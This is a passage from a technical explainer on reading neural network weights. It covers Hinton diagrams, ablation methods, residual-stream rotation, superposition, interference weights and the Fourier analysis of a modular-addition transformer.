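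Their program lets the user select one voxel or a whole region, then draws each connection with a width based on path products and the selected data. The thick lines came from position and brightness for a voxel outside the brain, and from everything except the sharpness of the change for one inside it. A Hinton diagram can't show this difference because it shows only the weights, which were the same in both cases.

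Tzeng and Ma adapted Garson's method for groups of voxels. They say they divide each first-layer weight by the input's mean to allow for inputs of different sizes, but it seems they should multiply instead. If one input has a mean of 0.1 and a weight of 10, and another has a mean of 1 and a weight of 1, each contributes 1 on average. Multiplying the weights by the means gives 1 for both, whereas dividing gives 100 and 1. The division may be a slip in the text, since they do multiply by the mean when they calculate the hidden units' activities. Neither version would work for the full data set if the inputs were standardised, because every mean would be 0.

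They also sized each hidden unit by its share of the hidden layer's total activity when the inputs are at their means. In a network that finds boundaries in the scan, they removed the four hidden units that looked least important. Classification then took 15 per cent less computation, and the result differed from the original by about 0.5 per cent, so those four units did very little on this scan. It is less clear that the sizes identified them as unimportant. The formula leaves out the outgoing weights, so a unit that is always fully on would look large even if its outgoing weight were zero. Tzeng and Ma also don't report removing four other units for comparison.

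A spam filter with 82 inputs and 100 hidden units was harder to read. Its first layer alone had 8,200 weights, which made the drawing cluttered. The final diagram showed only the inputs, arranged by how often each word appeared in spam and sized by its importance. "Free" and "need" were large. "Http" was smaller, although almost every spam message contained it, because it was common in ordinary email too.

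Tzeng and Ma found that a network with few hidden units relied more on a voxel's brightness and the sharpness of the change than on the voxel's neighbours. With more hidden units, the neighbours became more important and the other two inputs less so, because a larger network could work out both from the neighbours. They checked this for the larger network that finds the brain by training it without those two inputs, and the error hardly changed. The importance of brightness therefore depended partly on how many hidden units they had chosen, and not only on the properties of brains.

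## Testing a reading against what the network does

Tzeng and Ma treated their reading of the weights as a hypothesis and tested it by retraining their network without two of its inputs. Any reading of a Hinton diagram needs testing too. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because a reading that fails one of them needs no further work.

### Predicting outputs

Correct predictions for the four training patterns are weak evidence for a reading, because anyone who knows that the network has learned XOR can make them without looking at the diagram. Predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 are more informative, provided the reader writes them down before running the network.

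According to the earlier reading of the 1986 network, the output is on unless the hidden unit or both inputs turn it off. The two inputs have equal weights, so only their sum, s, matters. The hidden unit's total input is 2.2 − 6.4s, which reaches zero at s = 0.34. With the hidden unit off, the output's total is 6.3 − 4.2s, which reaches zero at s = 1.5. The output should therefore be above 0.5 when s is between 0.34 and 1.5.

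| Both inputs set to | s | Prediction | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | off | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | on | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | off | 0.22 |

The middle row rules out a looser reading in which the network rounds each input to 0 or 1 and then applies XOR. But correct predictions of the output can't show that a reading is right about the hidden units, because the flipped version of this network gives the same output as the original for every input, even though its hidden unit is on when the original's is off.

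### Recording activity and plotting the surface

To check a claim about a hidden unit, one can run each input through the network and write down the unit's activity. *Learning Internal Representations* includes such a table for a network with four inputs and four hidden units that learned parity, which means giving 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. The hidden units turn off one by one as more inputs turn on:

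| Inputs on | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | 0 |
| 1 | 1011 | 1 |
| 2 | 1010 | 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 1 |
| 4 | 0000 | 0 |

The hidden layer's response depends only on how many inputs are on, so the 16 input patterns produce five hidden patterns. A reading that assigned each hidden unit to a particular input would not match this behavior.

Activities also show intermediate values. In the same chapter, an encoder with eight patterns and three hidden units uses an activity of 0.5 in four of its eight codes. Rounding 0.5 down turns both (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5) into (0, 0, 0), and rounding it up turns both (0.5, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0.5) into (1, 0, 1). Someone who treated the hidden units as only on or off would wrongly conclude that the network confuses two patterns.

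For a network with two inputs, a plot of the decision surface covers the cases in between by showing the output at every point on a fine grid. cybertronai used 200 × 200 points for its XOR network. The 1986 network's surface is a diagonal band of high outputs with straight, parallel edges at s = 0.33 and s = 1.50, almost exactly as expected from the reading. A surface can rule out one of the two families of XOR solutions, since they differ at the midpoint, but flipped or reordered versions of one network have the same surface.

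None of this shows how much the output depends on a given hidden unit. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues removed units in many combinations from a network that predicts a chaotic series of numbers (*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, 2024). One unit contributed a great deal to the output even though its activity barely fluctuated. The weakly active second hidden unit in Bland's puzzling XOR network is a simpler example.

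### Multiplying weights by activity

Sanger proposed in 1989 that people should look at the product of the two. Shultz and Elman (1994), in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, define a contribution as

c = v × y × (sign of the target)

where v is the weight from a unit to the output, y is the unit's activity for the current input, and the sign is +1 if the output should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer. Path products, by contrast, leave out the activity. These are the contributions in the 1986 network:

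| Inputs | Bias | Skip connections | Hidden unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −6.3 | 0 | 8.46 | 2.16 |
| 01 or 10 | 6.3 | −4.2 | −0.14 | 1.96 |
| 11 | −6.3 | 8.4 | 0.00 | 2.10 |

As before, the hidden unit matters only for input 00. Its activity is close to 0 for both 01 and 11, although their correct outputs are opposite, so hidden activity alone can't explain the difference. Shultz and Elman's networks had many skip connections, so they adopted contributions rather than rely on hidden activity alone.

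Shultz and Elman trained three networks on a version of XOR with 100 pairs of inputs between 0 and 1. The networks added hidden units as they learned and reached different solutions, but in all three the contributions formed four clusters of 25, one for each quadrant of the input square. Part of this result is built into the method, because multiplying the contributions by the sign of the target puts the right answer into the data. In the table above, the bias contributes 6.3 or −6.3 depending only on the target, as it would in an untrained network with the same bias. Shultz and Elman acknowledge a case for leaving the sign out, since the network doesn't have the target when it computes its output.

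### A network that reads aloud

In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria (1997) compared several ways of studying a network with 300 hidden units that converts spelling into sounds. Its input is a window of 13 letters, and its output is the sound of the middle one. It learned all 2,998 one-syllable words in its training set, including irregular ones, and got 98.8 per cent of 166 made-up words right. The first layer alone has 101,400 weights, so he worked with the hidden units' activities instead. Each letter of each word produces 300 activities, which can be treated as a point in a 300-dimensional space.

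Cluster analysis groups points that are close together. It separated vowels, consonants and silent letters fairly well, but it put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", as though the network mispronounced the irregular words. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most, also misplaced many exceptions. Its first two directions accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation. Neither method uses the outgoing weights, so a difference that has no effect on the output units counts as much as one that determines the pronunciation.

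Bullinaria also tried discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups chosen in advance, here words with a long or a short "i". It separated the 160 points perfectly, but it did so equally well when he assigned them to the groups at random. In 300 dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate so few points. Repeating an analysis with random labels is an easy check on any pattern found in hidden activity.

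The clearest picture came from the network's output weights. For each sound, Bullinaria multiplied the hidden activities by the weights to that output unit, summed the products and subtracted the threshold. This is the unit's total input, so a word that the network pronounces correctly must fall on the right side of the boundary. The distance from the boundary is more informative. The closest words were exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations such as "wind".

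If the picture is right, damage should affect these words first. Bullinaria tested this by multiplying every weight and threshold by a number between 0 and 1 and gradually reducing it. The hidden activities then drift towards 0.5, and the total for output j drifts towards

A_j = ½ Σ_i W_ij − θ_j

where W_ij is the weight from hidden unit i and θ_j is the threshold. These end points averaged −50.3, with a standard deviation of 10.2, so all the words moved in much the same direction and those nearest a boundary crossed it first. The early errors were mostly on rare exceptions, which the network tended to pronounce by the regular rule, as if "pint" rhymed with "tint". People with surface dyslexia make similar errors. Four other kinds of damage, including removing random hidden units, gave a similar pattern. This is better evidence than the plot itself, because the damage could have affected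 other words first.

Bullinaria also describes how he and Chater used contributions to estimate how fragile a network is. They divided each contribution by the output's total input, including the threshold. If this ratio, C, is greater than 1, removing that contribution reverses the sign of the total. In a simple test network, every pattern depended on at least one such contribution with the smallest possible hidden layer, but none did with more than about 150 hidden units. Lower ratios matter when several connections fail together, since losing two contributions with C just above 0.5 can also reverse the sign. Bullinaria found it worrying that a reasonably robust network needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

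The 1986 XOR network has only one hidden unit, the minimum. For the pattern 00, the ratio of that unit's contribution to the output unit's total input is 8.46/2.16 = 3.9. For the other patterns the ratio is negative or close to 0. This agrees with the earlier prediction that removing the hidden unit would make only the answer to 00 wrong.

### Removing the hidden unit

Ways to remove a unit include zero ablation, which sets its activity to 0, and mean ablation, which holds it at its average. For this hidden unit, the average over the four patterns is about 0.23.

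| Inputs | Intact network | Hidden unit at 0 | Hidden unit at 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Zero ablation confirms the prediction and leaves a NAND network. Mean ablation also makes 00 wrong, but it pushes the outputs for 01 and 10 just below 0.5 as well. Fixing the hidden unit's activity at its mean, 0.23, subtracts 2.2 from the output unit's total for every input, which is equivalent to lowering the output bias from 6.3 to 4.1. Describing the experiment only as "the hidden unit was ablated" therefore doesn't distinguish between the two results.

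Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale that makes sense of the difference. It uses pairs of inputs with opposite answers. A dose of 1 leaves the unit's activity alone, −1 replaces it with the activity for the other input, and 0 is halfway between. For the pair 00 and 01, the doses are:

| | 00 | 01 |
|---|---|---|
| zero ablation | −1.03 | 1.03 |
| mean ablation | −0.51 | 0.51 |

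Zero ablation changes the unit's activity on input 00 slightly more than a full swap does, and hardly changes it on input 01. Mean ablation moves the unit's activity on 00 three-quarters of the way to its activity on the partner input, and on 01 a quarter of the way.

A third method, resample ablation, replaces the unit's activity with its activity on another input. For input 01, using the activity from 10 or 11 leaves the output near 0.88, but using the activity from 00 lowers it to 0.002. This method avoids values such as 0.23, which the unit never has on a real input, but the result depends on which input is chosen. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a fourth method, which fixes the unit at the constant that gives the smallest error. For the 1986 network, using squared error, that constant is about 0.003, so the result is nearly the same as zero ablation.

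That agreement is a coincidence, because it depends on which version of the network training happened to reach. In the flipped version, setting the hidden unit to 0 gives outputs of 0.04 or less for all four patterns, so the network always answers "off". The two versions compute the same function but fail in different ways under this test. The other three methods give the same result for both versions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that earlier researchers had also called the zero point arbitrary, and explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies between inputs but preserve whatever is constant.

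### When the tests disagree

The choice between setting a unit to 0 and fixing it at its mean matters most for saturated units. Suppose the 1986 network had an extra hidden unit with incoming weights of 3 and 3, a bias of 10 and an outgoing weight of −5, and that its output bias were 11.3 instead of 6.3. The extra unit is always on, so it acts as part of the output bias and the network still computes XOR. Setting the unit to 0 raises every output to at least 0.94, which makes it look essential, but fixing it at its mean changes nothing, which shows that it carries no information about the inputs.

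Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found what looks like the same thing in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 selected hidden units to 0 cut the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, whereas doing the same to 12 random units made almost no difference. But replacing the selected units' activities with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the activities were nearly the same for every question. On its own, the first result would normally count as good evidence that the selected units carry information about capitals.

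A unit can have large weights and still never turn on. One with incoming weights of 10 and 10 and a bias of −30 has some of the largest squares in the diagram, but its total input never rises above −10 for the four XOR patterns, so no standard ablation of it will have any effect. This refutes the claim that the unit matters for XOR, but the unit could still matter for larger inputs, since two inputs of 2 would turn it on.

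Removing one unit at a time can mislead when units are duplicated, making each copy look essential or useless. If the 1986 hidden unit is copied and its outgoing weight is split into −4.7 and −4.7, removing either copy raises the output for 00 to 0.89. If both copies keep the full weight of −9.4, the network computes XOR with both copies or with either one alone. Removing both raises the output for 00 to 0.998, so a single ablation that has no effect can't show that a unit is idle.

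Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a similar problem in a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing one unit hardly changed the score, but cutting only that unit's connection to itself harmed performance more than cutting any other connection. Presumably, without this connection the unit sends misleading signals, which is worse than sending none. When Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged the effect of removing each unit over many combinations of other removals, this unit was the most influential.

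Testing every combination is possible only for small sets, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) starts from a chosen set of removed parts and looks for others whose removal matters more once those are gone. Researchers often call such parts backups and say that the network repairs itself. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that anything new switches on. In four language models, they gradually changed the signal from one or two important units and measured how much each of 81 later parts affected the answer. For 68 of them, the effect changed roughly in proportion to the change in the signal. Most of the 68 had already been counteracting the important units, so removing the signal only reduced that counteraction. Straight lines fitted to the measurements also predicted fairly well the effects of signal changes left out of the fit, but only within the range of natural activities.

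Removing part of a network may have a large effect that isn't specific to one task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the parts of five language models that mattered for each of six tasks. When they worked with whole blocks of units, removing the parts for one task damaged another task about as much as removing that task's own parts. The damage was much more specific when they worked with individual hidden units. The equivalent test for Hinton's family-tree network would be to remove the unit that seems to encode generation. If the reading is right, the network should then give answers from the wrong generation but the right nationality. A general increase in errors would count against the reading.

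### Other seeds and rival readings

Retraining with other seeds tests a different claim, that the task leads networks to this solution. If the matched networks have different weights, that claim is wrong, but the reading of the first network may still be correct. Similar weights across seeds don't confirm a reading either, because someone can misread the same pattern in every network.

Several readings may also pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to try every sub-network. They found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and each had, on average, about 536 ways to assign logic gates to its units. None of the many networks they trained in a larger experiment had exactly one such explanation.

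Some of the 85 sub-networks describe the full network better than others, because a part that can compute XOR alone isn't necessarily the part the full network uses. For example, either of the two full-strength copies of the duplicated hidden unit is enough, but the intact network uses both, and its output for 00 is 0.00002 instead of 0.10. Comparing exact outputs can therefore rule out some explanations that would pass a check of only whether the answers are right. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, although the number showed no clear further drop beyond four gates.

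## Why the diagram stops working in larger models

Méloux and colleagues checked a three-unit XOR layer exhaustively, but nobody can do that for a language model. The number of weights is one reason large models are hard to read, but there are several others, and some of them can spoil even a diagram with only four squares.

### Too many squares

A digit network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and ten outputs has

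784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960

weights. That is five times the limit that gghinton suggests, but a patient person can still look at all of them. The first layer has 12,544 of the weights, which fit into 16 images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the other 416 fit into two small grids.

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One of its matrices has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, or 2,359,296 weights, and the model has 24 matrices of this size. If each cell were 8 pixels wide, a Hinton diagram of one matrix would fill about 73 ordinary computer screens (1,920 × 1,080 pixels). Reading that diagram at one second per weight would take 27 days without a break, compared with 3.6 hours for the digit network.

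The number of paths grows even faster than the number of weights. In the digit network, a signal can get from one pixel to one output by 16 × 16 = 256 routes, so there are about two million path products. Adding them up for each pixel shortens the list, but it can hide paths that cancel out.

Interpreting the matrix is harder than drawing it. A heat map with one pixel per weight would fit on a single high-resolution screen, but the viewer would still not know what any row or column stood for.

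### Rows and columns without names

Most of the readings so far were of hidden units connected directly to labelled inputs or outputs. In the digit network, the 256 weights between the two hidden layers have no labels at either end. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that the channels in AlexNet also lose their meaning after the first layer.

Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer has a weight of 5 from each of two units in the first, and a bias of −7.5. It comes on only when both of them are on. What that means for the network's inputs, A and B, depends on the first layer:

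| First sending unit | Second sending unit | The receiving unit computes |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | AND |
| OR | NAND | XOR |
| A without B | B without A | nothing, because it is never on |

The receiving unit's three squares are the same in every row. A reader can work out what the first-layer units do and use the answers as labels for the next layer, but any mistake then carries over into every later layer, and GPT-2 small has 12 layers.

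### Coordinates that can be rotated

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of hidden units much like those in earlier sections. Both parts multiply the vector by a matrix to get their input, then multiply their results by another matrix before adding them back to the vector.

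In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. They point out that you could rotate it without changing the model's behaviour, as long as you also rotated every matrix that writes to it or reads from it.

Here is an example in two dimensions. One unit writes the vector (1, 0), and a later unit reads it with weights of (1, 0). The signal that gets through is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both lists become (0.71, 0.71), and the signal is 0.71² + 0.71², which is still 1 apart from rounding. A second pair of units can use the other coordinate:

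| | Original coordinate 1 | Original coordinate 2 | Rotated coordinate 1 | Rotated coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| writer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| writer 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| reader 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| reader 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

In the original Hinton diagram, each unit has one white square, so it is easy to see that coordinate 1 connects writer 1 to reader 1. In the rotated diagram, every cell has a square of the same size, some white and some black, and both coordinates seem to mix the two messages. The network computes the same function in both cases. Reordering and flipping hidden units gives a finite number of equivalent diagrams, but the coordinates can be rotated by any angle, so infinitely many diagrams represent the same function.

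*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule. Under a rotation Q, the vector x becomes Qx, a reading matrix W_in becomes W_in Qᵀ, and a writing matrix W_out becomes Q W_out. Qᵀ undoes the rotation before the signal reaches the hidden units, so the rule holds for any activation function.

The hidden units' activities can't be rotated in this way. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So in the GPT-2 matrix, the 3,072 hidden units are distinct things we could hope to name, while the 768 coordinates are largely arbitrary.

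"Largely" is needed because many transformers subtract the average of a vector's coordinates from each one before reading the vector, as part of a step called LayerNorm. This turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) but turns the rotated version, (0.71, 0.71), into (0, 0). Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, left out the subtraction and found that their models performed just as well. When they then applied random rotations to every matrix in a trained model, the loss barely changed. Training from a different seed changed it much more.

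They also found that some coordinates in trained models sometimes take extreme values. A typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. After ruling out LayerNorm and rounding errors, they tentatively attributed these to Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. As *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains, rotating the weights, training, and undoing the rotation gives the same model as training without rotation if you use plain gradient descent, but a different one if you use Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides good evidence for this explanation. Its modified version of Adam makes the adjustment in rotated coordinates, and the extreme values almost disappear.

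These special coordinates don't make the diagram easier to read, because their values can be up to 20 times as large as those of any other coordinate. A small square on one of them may therefore matter as much as a square with 20 times the area elsewhere.

Rotation also makes it harder to compare models trained from different seeds. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same architecture learn the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Even if this is true, rotating one model's diagram wouldn't make it match another's. The paper reports that rotation aligns the models' activations but not their weights, because each part of the model can do the same job with different weights.

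Multiplying a writing matrix by a later reading matrix is one way to remove the arbitrary coordinates. In the example, the product gives a weight of 1 from each writer to its own reader and 0 to the other, with or without the rotation. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Each entry is a sum of path products over all the coordinates.

Virtual weights are hard to read because the residual stream has too few dimensions for each message to have its own direction. A block of hidden units typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the units in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1.

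### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what a network does when it has too few dimensions. Their inputs are "features", which stand for properties such as whether an image contains a floppy ear. The network has to squeeze n features into m dimensions and then recover them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, h is the shorter hidden vector and x′ is the reconstruction. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The model uses the same weights to write features into h and to read them out, so WᵀW contains the virtual weight from every feature to every other. Rotating h would change W but not WᵀW. Many of the paper's figures are weight diagrams that show WᵀW and the biases as grids of coloured cells.

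If the network recovered every feature perfectly, the grid would have a white square in each cell on the diagonal and nothing elsewhere. That is impossible with more features than dimensions. When most features were active most of the time, the network gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When features were sparse (each was usually zero), the network kept more of them by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

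With five features and two dimensions, the sequence was:

| How often each feature is zero | What the network represents |
|---|---|
| never | the two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | four features, in two pairs that point in opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | all five, at the corners of a pentagon |

Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, their overlaps are cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81. The grid of virtual weights is then:

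| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 | from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| to 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| to 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| to 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| to 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

Drawn as a Hinton diagram, this would have ten black squares, each covering 81 per cent of its cell. They appear because five directions have to fit in a plane. A reader would naturally mistake them for strong inhibition between particular pairs of features, although the features in this experiment are independent and the network's only task is to copy them.

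The overlaps do little harm when only one feature is on. If feature 1 has a value of 1, the five totals are the first column of the table, and ReLU removes the two negative ones. A negative bias can remove the two totals of 0.31, and longer directions can restore what the bias subtracts from feature 1. A bias of −0.45 and directions 1.2 times as long would give almost exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The correction isn't perfect, because the same settings would turn a value of 0.5 into about 0.27.

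Two active features can cause a worse error. If features 1 and 3 are both on and there is no bias, the totals for the five outputs are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, so the strongest output is for feature 2, which is off. Two or more of the five features are on together in only 2.3 per cent of cases if each is on 5 per cent of the time, but in 81 per cent if each is on half the time. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse.

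Whether a network stores extra features also depends on the ReLU. Without one, negative overlaps cause as much error as positive ones, and Elhage and colleagues show that storing extra features is then never worthwhile. A feature's importance matters too, since the network may drop a feature that contributes little instead of storing it.

Superposition is easy to confuse with rotation because both can make a unit respond to several unrelated features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie at right angles but don't line up with the units, each unit responds to both, and rotating the directions into line with the units restores one feature per unit. The units for nationality and branch in the family-tree example were mixed in this way. The five features in the pentagon are in superposition, and no rotation can give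 each its own unit. Leaving out the diagonal, the squares of the overlaps in the pentagon's grid add up to 7.5, and Shi and colleagues' formula shows that no five directions of length 1 in a plane can have a smaller total.

The researchers chose the toy network's features, but a language model's features are usually unknown and have to be estimated. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still calls superposition a "hypothesized cause" of the difficulty of reading transformers. The pentagon may also make overlap look more accidental than it is. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange features that tend to occur together so that their overlap strengthens the signal. A white square between two related features may therefore be useful even if superposition produced it.

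### Connections that serve no purpose

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the term "interference weights" for the weights shown by squares like those off the diagonal of the pentagon's grid. An interference weight connects two features only because their directions overlap, and it doesn't help the network and may even make it worse. Interference weights would remain even if someone identified every feature correctly, because the connections between features still have to pass through too few dimensions.

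The researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. It has 100 × 100 = 10,000 virtual weights. Only the 100 on the diagonal correspond to its task, and the rest are interference. When they trained the network again from another seed, the useful weights were large and positive both times, while the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated. They could mostly pick out the useful weights by size in this network, but in a second one, with a more complicated task and 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. The researchers describe their note as very preliminary.

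In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found better evidence in a real, though tiny, language model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and measured how its loss changed when they removed individual virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. In a Hinton diagram of the weights from "IN", this weight would be the biggest white square.

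The other squares in that row would look substantial too, because the median weight is about a third the size of the largest. But the weights' effects on the model's predictions vary far more, with the median effect 10,000 times smaller than the largest. Big squares aren't always misleading, however. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights raised the scores of pieces of Chinese characters and improved the predictions.

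Even without the interference, the diagram would be too large to read. Writing out all the virtual weights turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 (the model's training loss was about 3.3), but that still left roughly 100 million. In a random sample, almost half of the weights seemed to help at least slightly. The researchers suspect that the remedy is a better choice of features, since the same model can need far fewer weights when described with different features.

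### Weights whose effect depends on the input

Even in an XOR network, a weight has no effect while the unit that sends through it is off. Attention adds another kind of dependence. For each token, an attention head gives every token up to that point a score, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then moves information from those tokens in proportion to their shares. The shares come from the softmax function:

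share of token i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

where s_i is the score of token i. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0. Their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If a weight of 5 carries some piece of information from the first token, it contributes 5 × 0.88 = 4.4. Now add a third token with a score of 4. The first token's share drops to 0.12, and the same weight contributes only 0.6. Nothing about the first token has changed.

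An attention head has one pair of matrices for the attention scores and another for the information it moves. A diagram of the second pair shows what the head would pass on from a given token, but not how much of it the head passes on in a particular sentence, which depends on the scores.

The final prediction involves a softmax as well, so a token's probability depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Turner and colleagues give the example of ACETYLCHOLINE, where the text so far ends in "IN" and the model should predict "E". The score for each possible next token is the sum of three contributions, one directly from the current token and its position, one from attention and one from the hidden units. The direct contribution is highest for "Mrs", the one from attention for "ely" and the one from the hidden units for "ATION", so looking for the largest weight in each part would give three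 wrong answers. The model still predicts "E" because it is the only candidate with a fairly high score in all three.

Cancellation can be just as misleading. One feature in the same model comes on almost only at line breaks in computer code. Information that attention brings from nearby code turns it on, while strong negative weights stop it from responding to other blank spaces. But its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which would suggest that it detects where a token is. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two effects together add little more than a constant.

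### A small network that needs a Fourier transform

If size were the main problem, a small transformer with labelled inputs and outputs should be readable. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied one that adds numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 hidden units. By my count, it has about 226,000 weights, a tenth as many as the single GPT-2 matrix.

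The labels help less than one would expect. Each input number has its own column in the first matrix, and when the columns are in order from 0 to 112, the weights in each row follow a mix of several waves. The squares still seem to change size and colour at random, because even a single wave can be hard to see. One that completes 42 cycles over the 113 columns begins 1, −0.69, −0.04, 0.75, −1.00, 0.63, and few people would recognise that as a smooth curve.

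A Fourier transform separates them. It rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the length of the list. Take the list 4, −1, −2, −1. To find how much of the one-cycle wave (1, 0, −1, 0) it contains, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add the results and divide by 2, the sum of the wave's own squares:

(4 × 1 + −1 × 0 + −2 × −1 + −1 × 0) / 2 = 3

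The same calculation with the two-cycle wave (1, −1, 1, −1), dividing by 4, gives 1. The list contains none of the sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) and no constant. The diagram now needs two squares instead of four, and no information is lost, because 3 times the first wave plus the two-cycle wave gives back the original list. For a list of 113 numbers, there are 56 cosine waves, 56 sine waves and a constant.

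Nanda and colleagues applied the transform across the 113 input numbers and measured each wave's total length over the 128 coordinates, which doesn't change when the residual stream is rotated. Only six of the 56 frequencies had a noticeable length, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that maps the hidden units to the 113 answers has 57,856 entries, but the cosine and sine waves of those five frequencies reproduce it with an error of less than 0.55 per cent.

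Many of the hidden units became readable too. For each of 433 of the 512 units, a single frequency accounts for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. For the 44 units that go with frequency 14, a heat map of the transformed outgoing weights shows only two sizeable components, the cosine and sine of that frequency, so each of these units can in effect be drawn with two squares instead of 113.

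From these patterns, Nanda and colleagues worked out a method of addition. For each frequency k, with w = 2πk/113, the first matrix turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Attention and the hidden units combine them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. The score for each possible answer c is then a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Every term is at its maximum when c is the correct answer. One frequency wouldn't separate the answers well, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998 of the maximum, but different frequencies give their near misses to different wrong answers.

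Ablations supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

Later studies confirmed the waves but disagreed about how networks combine them. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues distinguished a "clock" method, which adds the angles as above, from a "pizza" method, which adds the two points on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined networks that were supposed to use different methods and found nearly identical pizza-type structures in their first layer of hidden units. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the opposite for its own networks, which all scored at least 0.976 on a measure for which Zhong and colleagues had reported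 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. It also reports that each method's formulas explain 81 per cent of the variance in the other's pattern, so a good fit alone can't show which method a network uses.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the hidden units work together in a simpler network, without attention, that adds modulo 23. After a Fourier transform, a heat map of the network's weights has one large frequency in each hidden unit's row. A single unit gives a noisy answer, but the 512 units cover all 11 frequencies with evenly spread starting points, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their outputs.

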